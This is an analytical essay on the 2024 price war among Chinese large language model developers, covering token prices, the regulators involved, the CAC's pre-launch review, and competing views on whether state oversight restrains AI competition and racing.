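# The 2024 price war among Chinese AI model developers and what it shows about state restraint of competition

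## The price cuts of May 2024 and the bodies that could have intervened

In May 2024, Chinese developers of large language models cut their prices for business customers by up to 97 percent within about two weeks and made some models free. These AI systems are trained on text and can answer questions, write and code. The developers included the internet groups Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), the voice-technology company iFlytek, and two younger companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. The press soon called this a price war.

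The Chinese state has broad power over all of these companies, but no public order to stop the cuts has come to light. The episode therefore bears on whether the state makes Chinese AI companies compete less hard than they otherwise would. Those who think official oversight restrains commercial rivalry have to explain why it did not do so here. Others take the price war as a sign that rivalry is unchecked, perhaps also in how fast companies release new models. Prices may also have followed falling costs, in which case officials had little to restrain and the episode is weak evidence for either view.

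### Tokens, API prices and inference

A business that builds a product on a model usually sends text over the internet to the developer's computers, through an application programming interface (API), and receives the model's reply the same way, instead of running the model itself. The developer counts the text in tokens and charges a price for each one. DeepSeek's price page, *Models & Pricing*, defines a token as the smallest unit of text that the model recognises, which can be a word, a number or a punctuation mark. In 2024 Chinese companies mostly quoted API prices in yuan per thousand tokens. Multiplying these by a thousand gives prices per million tokens, which are easier to compare. One yuan was worth about 14 US cents.

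Customers pay for inference, the running of a trained model to produce answers. Inference takes expensive hardware. DeepSeek-V2, the model that started the price war by most accounts, has 236 billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts), and DeepSeek says that running it at its standard precision requires eight graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most Chinese developers set separate prices for input and output tokens because reading a request and writing a reply use different amounts of computing, according to *大模型为何纷纷降价* (吴 and 崔, 2024), a Science and Technology Daily article on why model prices fell.

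The amount of text in a token varies between models. *Zhipu AI announces second price cut in a month* (Dong, 2024) equates 1,000 tokens with around 750 English words or 500 Chinese characters. *ByteDance surprises AI rivals with ultra-low cost Doubao model* (Dong, 2024) reports ByteDance's own conversion as 2 million Chinese characters to 1.25 million tokens, or 1,600 characters per 1,000 tokens. This roughly threefold difference hardly matters beside a 97 percent price cut, but it could reverse the order of two prices that are close together, as several were by late May.

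### From DeepSeek-V2 to Tencent

The leading Chinese models were expensive at the start of May 2024. 53AI (2024), a Chinese AI services company, compiled list prices as of 17 May, when most of the large companies had not yet cut them. Baidu's ERNIE 4.0 and Alibaba's qwen-max cost 120 yuan per million tokens, Tencent's Hunyuan-pro and Zhipu's GLM-4 cost 100, and many smaller models cost between 5 and 25. Earlier price reductions had been modest. In November 2023 Baidu changed how it counted tokens, which amounted to a 20 percent price cut, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*.

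DeepSeek, backed by the quantitative hedge fund High-Flyer, released DeepSeek-V2 on 6 May 2024 at 1 yuan per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. KrASIA, 吴 and 崔, and Chen and Zheng (2024) in *Baidu Follows Alibaba’s Steep LLM Price Cut* all give this release date. Zhipu, a Beijing company with roots in Tsinghua University, then cut the price of its entry-level model, GLM-3-Turbo, from 5 yuan to 1. KrASIA dates this cut to 11 May and Chen and Zheng date it to 13 May, but on either date Zhipu moved before any of the internet groups. It also raised the free allowance for newly registered users from 5 million tokens to 25 million, according to Pandaily's *Baidu Announces Two Main Large Models Will Be Available for Free*.

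On 15 May ByteDance's cloud unit, Volcano Engine, opened its Doubao models to outside developers and set Doubao Pro's first public price at 0.8 yuan per million input tokens. ByteDance had already tested the models internally and with selected partners for about a year, according to the South China Morning Post's *TikTok owner ByteDance launches low-cost Doubao AI models for enterprises* (2024).

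Alibaba responded on 21 May at an AI summit in Wuhan, where its cloud unit cut prices on nine Qwen models (Le, *Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance heat up price war in China’s AI market*). The steepest cut was to Qwen-Long, a model for very long documents, whose input price fell from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan (Chen 2024, *Alibaba Cloud Slashes Main AI Model Price by 97% to World's Lowest*). The company and the press rounded this 97.5 percent cut down to 97 percent. About four hours after Alibaba's announcement, Baidu made ERNIE Speed and ERNIE Lite free for all business users.

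iFlytek came next, on 22 May. It made its Spark Lite model free for good and offered the larger Spark Pro and Spark Max from 21 yuan. Tencent followed within hours, as Deng, in *Tencent is latest Chinese tech giant to enter LLM price war*, recounts, with one free model and reductions on three others. Futu's *Tencent's big deal join the war* gives Tencent's prices before and after. Zheng (2024), in *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War*, has Hunyuan-standard's input price falling by almost 88 percent, but that figure belongs to the long-text version, Hunyuan-standard-256k.

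List prices in yuan per million tokens, input / output:

| Date (2024) | Company | Model | Old price | New price | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V2 | new model | 1 / 2 | launch price |
| 11 or 13 May | Zhipu | GLM-3-Turbo | 5 / 5 | 1 / 1 | 80% |
| 15 May | ByteDance | Doubao Pro (32k) | no public price | 0.8 / 2 | launch price |
| 21 May | Alibaba | Qwen-Long | 20 / 20 | 0.5 / 2 | 97.5% / 90% |
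| 21 May | Baidu | ERNIE Speed | 4 / 8 | free | 100% |
| 21 May | Baidu | ERNIE Lite | 3 / 6 | free | 100% |
| 22 May | iFlytek | Spark Lite | uncertain | free | uncertain |
| 22 May | iFlytek | Spark Pro and Max | uncertain | from 21 | uncertain |
| 22 May | Tencent | Hunyuan-lite | 8 / 8 | free | 100% |
| 22 May | Tencent | Hunyuan-standard | 10 / 10 | 4.5 / 5 | 55% / 50% |
| 22 May | Tencent | Hunyuan-standard-256k | 120 / 120 | 15 / 60 | 87.5% / 50% |
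| 22 May | Tencent | Hunyuan-pro | 100 / 100 | 30 / 100 | 70% / none |

iFlytek's old prices are hard to pin down. 53AI lists its Spark 3.5 model at 240 yuan on 17 May, which would make it twice as expensive as ERNIE 4.0 and may be a misplaced decimal point.

Reports also disagree about who started the price war. Lv (2024), in *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Starts Price War in China's Enterprise LLMs Sector*, and Deng both date it from the Doubao launch. KrASIA calls DeepSeek-V2 the catalyst, and Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba Cloud triggers a fierce battle* (2024) also says DeepSeek started it. DeepSeek did move first, but ByteDance was the first of the internet groups to act, and the three others did so within a week of its launch. It is therefore fair to say that DeepSeek, a small developer, set the price level and that the much larger ByteDance turned it into a general contest. Who started the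 war matters for the argument about costs because DeepSeek presented its model as cheap to run by design.

### What a customer paid

Qwen-Long's price fell from 20 yuan per million input tokens on 20 May to 0.5 yuan a day later. This cut the cost of processing a billion input tokens, roughly 750 million English words, from 20,000 yuan to 500 yuan. The same number of tokens cost 800 yuan on Doubao Pro and 1,000 yuan on DeepSeek-V2.

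The three models differed less in total cost than in input price, because after 21 May they all cost 2 yuan per million output tokens. A customer using a billion input tokens and a billion output tokens would have paid 2,500 yuan for Qwen-Long, 2,800 for Doubao Pro and 3,000 for DeepSeek-V2. Before the cut, the same usage of Qwen-Long would have cost 40,000 yuan. The companies competed hardest on input prices, which were also the prices they advertised. 吴 and 崔 observe that input prices fell further than output prices across the market.

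These were small sums for companies of this size. According to Lv, ByteDance's models were handling 120 billion text tokens a day in mid-May. Charging Doubao Pro's input price for all of them would have brought in 96,000 yuan a day, about 13,000 US dollars. Baidu's cloud business had revenue of 4.7 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2024, 6.9 percent of it from generative AI, according to Pandaily. The companies and their critics disagreed about whether the new prices covered the cost of inference.

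### What the cuts left out

The price cuts applied only to token billing, subscriptions and API calls, according to *人工智能大模型“价格战”的原因及影响分析* (王 and 王, 2024), an analysis of the price war's causes and effects from the CCID think tank. Developers did not lower their prices for training, fine-tuning (further training of a model on a customer's own data) or deployment (setting up a model for a customer's own use). On Baidu's cloud platform, customers could now call the free models at no charge, but they still paid by use for deployment, fine-tuning, evaluation, data management and plug-ins.

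Most of the free models were lightweight. Baidu cut 3 or 4 yuan per million input tokens when it made ERNIE Lite and ERNIE Speed free. Alibaba cut 19.5 yuan from the price of Qwen-Long, which was a smaller cut in percentage terms. Baidu's flagship, ERNIE 4.0, still cost 120 yuan in the comparison that TMTPost published with iFlytek's announcement, and Tencent kept Hunyuan-pro's output price at 100 yuan. Zhipu also left its business models GLM-4 and GLM-4V at 100 yuan, according to both the CCID analysis by 王 and 王 and 53AI's price list of 17 May. Dong writes that Zhipu did cut the price of its most advanced version of GLM-4 in May, and that a second round on 5 June took more than half off its "most popular model". But Dong's new price for GLM-4, 0.10 yuan per thousand tokens (100 yuan per million), is the same as the old price on 53AI's list. The accounts conflict, and the price list and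 the CCID analysis, which agree with each other, are the better guide to what happened in May.

Some developers did not cut their prices. 01.AI, the start-up of investor and former Google executive Kai-Fu Lee, kept its Yi-Large model at 20 yuan, and Huawei had not lowered its prices when 王 and 王 wrote.

In its best-known claim, ByteDance advertised Doubao Pro as 99.3 percent cheaper than the industry average, a figure that *The race to lead China’s AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024) rightly attributes to the company itself. The figure compares list prices. At the launch, Tan Dai, the president of Volcano Engine, put the average for models of the same specification at 0.12 yuan per thousand tokens, or 120 yuan per million, compared with 0.8 yuan per million for Doubao Pro. Wallstreetcn identifies that 120 yuan as the price of a single product, Alibaba's top Qwen model. Doubao Pro's low price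 applied to the version that takes in up to 32,000 tokens at a time. Among other models with that capacity on 53AI's list, it was about 97 percent cheaper than Moonshot's at 24 yuan, 92 percent cheaper than Tencent's Hunyuan-standard at 10 yuan, and 20 percent cheaper than DeepSeek's at 1 yuan. The Doubao Pro version that takes in 128,000 tokens cost 5 yuan for input and 9 for output, more than GLM-3-Turbo, which had the same capacity. Although 0.8 yuan was still a low price, the 99.3 percent figure measures its distance from the most expensive models on the market and doesn't show ByteDance's costs or how far it had cut any earlier price of its own.

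### The rest of 2024

Prices kept falling after May, but more slowly and among more expensive models. On 5 July Baidu introduced ERNIE 4.0 Turbo at 30 yuan for input and 60 for output and cut prices on earlier ERNIE models by up to 83 percent, as Bloomberg (2024) reported. In September Tencent released Hunyuan Turbo at half the price of its predecessor; 环球网's *腾讯推出新一代大模型“混元Turbo” 定价低 50%* (2024) adds that its inference cost was also half. That autumn DeepSeek's price page still listed 1 yuan for input and 2 yuan for output, and it had added a rate of 0.1 yuan for input that the system had recently processed and stored.

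In December ByteDance charged 3 yuan per million tokens for a new Doubao model that interprets images. The Star's *TikTok parent ByteDance intensifies China AI rivalry with 85% price cut* describes this as 85 percent below the industry average, so the percentage again compares a launch price with rivals' prices. By then, Tan said, daily use of the Doubao models had reached 4 trillion tokens, 33 times the May level.

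### The four regulators

Four central bodies had powers or duties relevant to the price war. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) enforces competition and pricing law and is the most obvious body to act against below-cost pricing (selling a service for less than it costs to provide). Chinese law forbids this only under certain conditions, so a very low price is not in itself an offence. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, shares responsibility for price policy and weighs prices against wider economic goals, including the spread of new technology.

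The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) both promotes and supervises the industry. CCID, the think tank behind the analysis by 王 and 王, belongs to this ministry. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reviews generative AI services before developers offer them to the public. It also keeps the algorithm registry, and Lv says Doubao was among the first models to pass registration. The CAC thus had the most direct control over whether a model could reach the public, but no particular responsibility for its price.

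Chinese regulators can warn companies without opening a case or imposing a penalty by summoning them to a formal talk (*yuetan*). Officials use the word *neijuan*, or "involution", for competition they dislike, in which rivals wear each other down without improving the product. In May 2024 the public tone was milder. *Chinese tech giants slash LLM prices* (Fan, 2024), an article in the state-run China Daily, reported industry experts' view that the cuts would speed up commercial use of AI. A private warning would leave no public trace, so the absence of a known order does not prove that officials said nothing.

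### Prices, releases and content

State restraint here means official action that makes companies compete less hard. It can apply to prices, as when a regulator tells companies to stop selling at a loss; to release timing and testing, as when a developer has to hold a model back until it passes a safety evaluation; or to content, as when the state limits what a model may tell its users. A state can impose one of these without the others. A developer might spend months satisfying the CAC that its chatbot handles political subjects acceptably, then sell access to the model at any price it likes, without anyone having checked whether the model helps with cyberattacks. Neither strict control of content nor tolerance of low prices therefore shows whether the state would slow a release on safety grounds.

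Much of the interest in the episode comes from worry about racing, which means developing or releasing AI faster, or with less testing, than a developer would choose if rivals were not doing the same. A price war is only indirect evidence about racing, because a company can cut the price of an available model without hurrying any research or skipping any test. Baidu had released ERNIE Speed and ERNIE Lite in March, two months before it made them free, and Zhipu's cut also applied to a model already on sale. ByteDance undercut nearly everyone, but it entered the market late, opening Doubao to outside developers after about a year of testing with partners and months after Alibaba and Tencent had given business customers access to their models. A company can also race without changing its prices, by rushing out an expensive model ahead of a competitor.

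Deployment pressure, the commercial or political pressure to put a model into wide use sooner or more broadly, links the two. A rival's low price can push a developer to release its next model earlier, or to place the current one in more products before anyone has studied how it behaves there. Price cuts also increase use directly, so a flaw in a model reaches more people. Lower prices can also have the opposite effect, since a developer with less revenue has less to spend on new models and on testing. Prices alone don't show which effect was stronger in 2024. Finding out would require release dates, records of how long each company tested its models, and cases in which a rival's move or an official's instruction changed a release date or the time spent on testing.

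## The view that state oversight tempers commercial competition

Baidu had to wait more than five months in 2023 for government approval to open its chatbot to the general public. It presented Ernie Bot in March, soon after ChatGPT had made such products famous, but let in only invited users. The National's *Baidu's ChatGPT-like Ernie bot leads public release of generative AI apps* (2023) reports that the waiting list passed 30,000 corporate clients and later reached about 1.2 million, after which Baidu stopped disclosing the figure. The company opened the service to everyone on 31 August.

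Delays like this one are the best evidence for the view that the Chinese state restrains commercial rivalry in AI. On this view, Chinese developers race less than they would if left alone, because the party-state can block a launch or punish a company, and has recently done both.

### Who holds the view

Official Chinese doctrine treats private capital as useful but in need of supervision. In a December 2021 speech, published as *The Correct Understanding of Major Theoretical and Practical Problems of China’s Development* (2022), President Xi Jinping blamed a lack of supervision for the "disorderly" expansion of capital in some fields. He called for "traffic lights" for all kinds of capital and said the aim was to keep capital orderly rather than eliminate it. The People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, soon explained that the lights should ensure that businesses "obey the leadership of the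 party", according to Caixin's *Businesses Should Abide by ‘Traffic Lights’ in Capital Expansion, People’s Daily Says* (2022). In April 2022 Xi told the Politburo that capital would do "immeasurable harm" if left unregulated and unrestrained, CGTN's *Xi stresses further regulations on capital expansions* (2022) reported.

These statements are about capital in general. In the 2021 speech, Xi said officials should fight monopoly, profiteering, "sky-high prices", malicious hype and unfair competition. Selling too cheaply might count as unfair competition, but most of the list concerns companies that charge too much or grow too powerful.

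Officials later used similar language about AI. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared regulation to a car's brakes, without which no driver feels safe stepping on the gas. He also said that China would not engage in "excessive international competition", according to the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), but he was speaking of rivalry between countries. That August, Zhang Kailin, an NDRC official, promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" in AI, as Fortune (2025) reported, but this referred to provinces that duplicate one another's investments. Neither official promised to make Alibaba and ByteDance compete less on price or release dates. SAMR came closer to such a promise in September 2026, when its vice minister Shu Wei said that regulators would steer companies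 away from a "race to the bottom" and inspect the costs and prices of those engaged in "malicious" price-cutting. Shu's announcement came more than two years after the AI price cuts, and Global Times' *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (2026) presents it as policy for the whole market.

Outside China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke make a related argument in The Wire China. They write that China does not appear to be racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks. They say the race is between US companies, which cite the threat of Chinese AGI when they lobby against regulation. They point to influential Chinese advisers who doubt that AGI is near and to AI+, a government programme that promotes the use of AI across the economy.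 They also see no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. This evidence concerns the Chinese state's aims and gives little support to the idea that the state holds companies back. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke even see signs of looser state control in an April 2025 law that promotes private business.

In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S*, Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, disputes the idea that American developers may as well race because China supposedly ignores safety. He discusses how seriously Chinese policy treats safety, not how intensely Chinese companies compete. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* comes closer to attributing the danger to unregulated business. It describes how US technology companies have used the story of a race with China to head off oversight since about 2018. If weak oversight lets American companies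 race, strong oversight might make Chinese companies race less, but that is an inference from the American case and needs evidence from China.

Some analysts reject the premise. China Brief (2025), a publication of the Jamestown Foundation, finds continuous interest in AGI in Party documents since 2017. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* acknowledges that Chinese developers talk less about AGI, but describes them as racing on efficiency, on adoption and on putting AI into cars, phones and robots. It attributes this to US chip controls and Beijing's industrial policy. The description fits the May 2024 price war rather well, since efficient models make lower token prices possible, and lower prices attract users. Chinese companies could compete hard for customers without racing to AGI.

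### Review before a public launch

The CAC's review is the most concrete mechanism supporters of this view can cite. It grew out of rules, in force since March 2022, that required companies to file with the regulator any recommendation algorithm that could influence public opinion. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) extended the system to generative AI from 15 August 2023. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms. *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 filings, reports that in practice this covers every model open to the public.

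A developer must finish its model before the regulator will review it. It then submits a security self-assessment and a description of how the system works. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) explains that the requirements for large models also cover security over the model's whole life, testing and keyword blocking. Officials then question the model. A July 2024 Financial Times report, quoted at length in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, said that the CAC put batches of questions to the models, many about politically sensitive subjects and Xi. An employee of a Hangzhou company said that a CAC team had come to its office for the audit. The company failed the first time without a clear explanation, asked other companies what to change, and passed on the second attempt after a process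 that took months. A developer that passes receives an official filing number and may launch its model.

According to Qian, the process usually takes two to five months for a newly developed model and two to three months for a service that uses an existing one. Every domestic developer faces this wait, and foreign competitors cannot easily exploit it because Article 20 of the Interim Measures lets the authorities block foreign services that break the rules. A Chinese company that spends another month on testing therefore risks less at home than it would in an open market.

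But if every company waits equally long for review, the first to submit a model is still likely to be the first to launch it, and a company can launch a month earlier by cutting a month from its own tests. The review discourages haste mainly because developers risk rejection, which delays them by further months, as the company in Hangzhou found. How much this helps safety depends on what the officials test for.

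The review is limited in scope. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so no one needs the CAC's permission to train a more powerful model. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) gives health care, public administration and industrial automation as examples of non-public uses outside the rules. Most new versions of a model also avoid review. Qian found that DeepSeek's V3 and R1, two quite different systems, share one entry in the register, and that few developers have refiled after an update. The Measures cover access through programming interfaces, the product whose price fell in May 2024, but they contain no rule about price.

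Local governments also pay companies to complete the filing process, which can reward launches even though filing delays them. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm, according to Pi and colleagues, and Qian reports that Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025.

Much of the delay before Ernie Bot's full launch was the time the government took to write its rules, which later entrants did not have to wait for. When Baidu presented the chatbot in March 2023, the government had no specific rules for generative AI. The CAC published a draft in April and the final text in July, and Baidu's full launch came 16 days after the Measures took effect. The delay was still a disadvantage for Baidu. Robin Li, its chief executive, expected "massive" public feedback that would help the company improve the app quickly, as DW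 reported, and until August Baidu had to do without most of it. Its rivals did not get far ahead in the meantime, because they needed clearance too. The government approved Baichuan and Zhipu in the same round, according to TRT World's *China's Baidu rolls out its ChatGPT rival ERNIE Bot to public* (2023).

### Inspections, summonses and penalties

The state can still intervene after a service launches. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires providers to cooperate with inspections and explain their training data and algorithms. Where no other law sets a penalty, Article 21 lets regulators issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order corrections. They can suspend the service if the company refuses to make corrections or the case is serious. With even less effort, regulators can summon a company to warn it that harsher measures may follow.

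In principle, these powers cover market conduct. Article 4 forbids providers to use their advantages in algorithms, data or platforms for monopoly or unfair competition. The seven bodies that signed the Measures include the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT, but not the competition regulator, SAMR, so the drafters probably did not have price wars in mind. No article regulates how fast a company may develop its next model.

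Officials can also control a company without using a published AI rule. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes reports that authorities in Zhejiang province screened investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders and told headhunters to leave its staff alone, and that some employees had handed in their passports. The paper suggests that companies that once had wide latitude over frontier safety (precautions against the severe risks of the most capable models) may now hesitate to depart from what the Party seems to want. Such pressure could slow a release or an expansion abroad without leaving a public record, or speed one up if officials wanted a national success. The reported steps protected DeepSeek's secrets and workforce, and none of them dealt with its prices.

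### The platform campaign of 2020 to 2022

Chinese technology companies have good reason to worry about displeasing the government. In November 2020 the authorities halted the stock market listing of Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, at the last minute. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 2.8 billion US dollars for monopolistic practices. In July 2021 they opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York. The Carnegie paper, which recounts these cases, adds that state entities took board seats at some technology companies and that the government nearly destroyed the for-profit tutoring industry. Several of today's leading AI companies went through this campaign, and Alibaba was one of its main targets.

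The campaign matters to the restraint view mainly because companies remember it. A regulator that has imposed a record fine may need only to hint at another, and executives may avoid conduct they think could provoke one. The penalties restrained market conduct, especially the use of a dominant position, and made companies more careful about listings and data. They didn't punish anyone for developing a technology too quickly. But the CAC gained a great deal of authority in those years, and the algorithm filing system that underlies the review of generative AI dates from the same period.

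Regulatory pressure had eased by the time of the AI price war. *'lowest price across the web' may constitute abuse of dominance*, a brief on platform regulation, dates the "regulatory storm" to 2020–21 and a shift to "normalised supervision" to 2022. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the change to a cycle in which Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel behind. ChatGPT made them feel behind, and the economy was weak. The CAC's April 2023 draft rules had required developers, among other things, to ensure that all their training data was true and accurate, which was practically impossible. Scholars objected in public, and companies, Baidu in particular, lobbied quietly. The final text asks providers only to take effective measures to increase accuracy. The NDRC, which has an interest in growth, was its second signatory, after the CAC.

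If Carnegie's account is right, the May 2024 price war came when officials were least inclined to restrain AI companies. Supporters of the restraint view can use this to explain why officials did not visibly intervene. But it also weakens their claim, because oversight would then relax whenever officials thought China was behind, which is when the pressure to race is greatest.

### The objection that the review is about content

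A review can delay launches and still do little for safety if the reviewers look mainly for political mistakes. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the CAC's standards are called AI safety standards but encode the Party's existing information controls, for example in how companies must filter training data. The Financial Times report supports this. Its sources said companies have to collect thousands of sensitive keywords and questions and should update the keywords weekly. A model should refuse no more than 5 percent of questions in the safety tests, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every difficult question. The developer has to work out which political answers are acceptable, which takes time and skilled staff.

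Officials check for more than political content, however. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compared government rules and company policies and found 20 risk categories in the Interim Measures alone. The Measures cover discrimination, privacy and harm to people's health. The accompanying security standard requires red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and sets a level of risk above which a company should not deploy the model.

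A better argument for this view rests on the institution more than on its present tests. Unlike most governments, China has a body that can keep a chatbot from the public until it passes an examination. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that assessment before release, monitoring afterwards and quick responses to known risks provide a foundation that the government could extend to much more severe threats. A national standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, sets security requirements from the collection of training data to monitoring after launch, although it is recommended, not mandatory. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law that October added language on monitoring AI risks. If the government decided to test every new model for dangerous capabilities, it would already have the companies' filings and a staff used to auditing them.

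This reply is convincing about what the state could do, but it doesn't show that anyone used the review this way in 2024. Progress since then has been limited. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that China still has no comprehensive AI law and that its rules do not cover AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The exemption for unreleased models is another gap, because some severe risks, such as the theft of a powerful model, arise before public launch.

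### What the view predicts for May 2024

According to the strong version of this view, regulators will restrain a price war that threatens to ruin the competitors. If so, the first large cuts in May 2024 should have led to a summons or a public warning within weeks, and companies should then have withdrawn their offers or at least stopped undercutting each other. Fear of punishment might also have restrained companies without any official action. In that case, Alibaba should have been slow to join because it had received a record fine only three years earlier, but it undercut ByteDance within a week.

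Defenders of the strong version could say that officials gave warnings in private. Price cuts did become less frequent after May, but that could also be because prices had little further to fall. In July 2024 the Politburo named involution as a problem, according to the brief on platform regulation, yet Tencent and ByteDance launched more low-priced models before the end of the year. Defenders could also say that the cuts were never ruinous, so officials had no reason to intervene. That may be true, but they would have to say beforehand what losses would count as ruinous, because otherwise no price war could count against their view.

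The weak version predicts only that safety and launch checks hold while prices fall. It would be wrong if companies had begun to offer unfiled models to the public, or if the CAC had approved models with little scrutiny so that Chinese developers could keep up with each other. There is no sign that companies offered unfiled models. On the CAC's scrutiny, the Carnegie Endowment counts 64 generative AI services filed in 2023 and 238 in 2024, and takes the increase as a sign that the CAC had become more confident of its control over content. But the Measures were in force for only four and a half months of 2023. If all 64 filings date from those months, the rate rose from about 14 a month to about 20. More applicants or more practised officials could explain that rise even if the tests were no looser.

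May 2024 was too early to test the weak version. Reviews took two to five months, so a new model released to the public in mid-May had gone to the regulator between mid-December and mid-March, well before the price war began. The price war could have affected only the reviews still under way and those of models submitted later, most of which would have launched from July onwards. The Financial Times report shows that in July the CAC was still making ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI take part in reviews, which is modest evidence that the checks stayed in force. But a company needed no new review to cut the price of a registered model, and in practice most companies did not seek one for a new version either. The weak version could therefore be correct even if developers released new versions of their models as fast as they liked.

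## The view that rivalry ran unchecked

Alibaba undercut ByteDance's price six days after ByteDance announced it, and Baidu responded to Alibaba in about four hours. Neither company behaved as if a regulator might object. People who think Chinese AI companies compete as hard as companies anywhere begin their case with the speed of these responses. They argue that neither the state nor executives' memories of the 2020 to 2022 platform campaign slowed the price war.

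Price wars were already common in Chinese business. Lim points to e-commerce, consumer devices and electric vehicles, where carmakers had undercut each other since Tesla first cut its prices in October 2022. Alibaba, Tencent and the retailer JD were also fighting over the price of cloud computing. In *A price war erupts among China's AI-model builders*, Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese AI at George Washington University, explains that OpenAI had a clear technological lead in the United States, but Chinese customers had no such benchmark for comparing products. Developers that could not win on technology therefore competed on price. There were also many developers, with more than 300 models on the Chinese market by June, according to Global Times' *CEOs of China's AI startups hail rapid development in domestic market* (2024).

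David Lin states the view most forcefully in *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026), an article for the US national security publication War on the Rocks. Lin calls the Chinese market the world's "most brutal AI capitalist knife fight" and argues that market forces drive it as much as state direction does. Companies cut prices until nobody has a margin left, and they poach each other's researchers. More than thirty provincial governments finance rival AI companies. Anhui province's AI plan cites competition with other regions, rather than Beijing's directives, as its reason for investing. Lin concludes that Beijing helped to create this rivalry and cannot fully control it. If so, parts of the state were intensifying a contest that other parts might have wanted to calm.

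Lin is less reliable on prices. The article mistakes ByteDance's claim that Doubao was 99 percent cheaper than rivals for a cut in Doubao's own price. Lin also expected DeepSeek's permanent 75 percent cut to the price of its V4-Pro model in May 2026 to set off another round of cuts. Yet Zhipu had raised the price of its GLM models three times by June, according to Cheng Zi's *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices*, an interview with ByteDance's cloud chief Tan Dai.

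American companies have since fought their own price war. In August 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80 percent, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of its most capable model. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) explains that both companies wanted to keep customers who were switching to cheaper Chinese models. Zhipu's chairman had predicted this in January, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI unicorns go public* (2026). The steepest Chinese cuts of 2024 were larger than these, so on price, at least, Chinese companies competed as hard as American ones.

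### Why companies matched the cuts

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance also run cloud businesses, which rent out storage and computing power. A customer that builds a product on one company's model is likely to rent other services from that company too. KrASIA describes the models as a "storefront" for these services. Baidu's free models fit this description, since customers still paid for the services around them.

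The cloud companies also had new competitors in China's big telecom companies, which are state-owned. Caixin Global's *Chinese Tech Giants Bet Big on AI to Boost Cloud Business* (2024) reports that the cloud companies cut model prices to stimulate cloud growth while competition from the telecom companies was increasing. Some of the pressure to cut prices therefore came from the state's own businesses. Tan confirmed the growth motive in the 2026 interview, saying that his unit's goal two years earlier had been a larger share of the cloud market.

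Low prices attract users, who supply data. 王 and 王, of the CCID think tank, argue that records of real conversations improve a model's accuracy more than fixed datasets do, and that developers in particular industries contribute specialised data. Gathering data was a more speculative motive for low prices than the cloud motive. 王 and 王 also ask the government for clearer rules on who owns such data and how companies may lawfully use it.

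A company that holds its price while others cut also risks losing developers, because switching from one API to another usually takes little work. A case from 2026 suggests how large the loss can be. In August, Zhipu released GLM 5.3 Flash with open weights, which anyone may download and run, and sold access through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. Twenty days later, 26 other companies were selling the same model, eight of them for less than Zhipu. Zhipu's share of the model's use on OpenRouter had fallen from 88 to 22 percent, according to Zhang's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, an article on a study by the research group Epoch AI. The models of May 2024 were similar rather than identical, so a company that held its price then would probably have lost customers more slowly.

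### An illustration with two companies

An invented example shows how these motives combine. Cloud companies A and B have 100 business customers between them. Each customer brings in a monthly profit of 6,000 yuan from cloud services. Model use adds 4,000 yuan at the old price and nothing at the new, lower price. If A and B charge the same price, they split the customers equally. If only one of them cuts its price, it gets 90 customers.

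Illustration only: monthly profit in thousands of yuan

| | B holds its price | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds its price** | A 500, B 500 | A 100, B 540 |
| **A cuts** | A 540, B 100 | A 300, B 300 |

If B holds its price, A earns 540 by cutting and 500 by holding. If B cuts, A earns 300 by cutting and 100 by holding. A therefore earns more by cutting in either case, and so does B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both firms cut and earn 300 each, although they would earn 500 each if both held.

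Suppose that B is a start-up with no cloud business. It would earn nothing from customers at the new price, so it does better to keep its old price. A still prefers to cut, and when it does, B's profit falls from 200 to 40. If this reasoning is right, cloud companies will match each other's price cuts, while start-ups will keep their prices and shrink.

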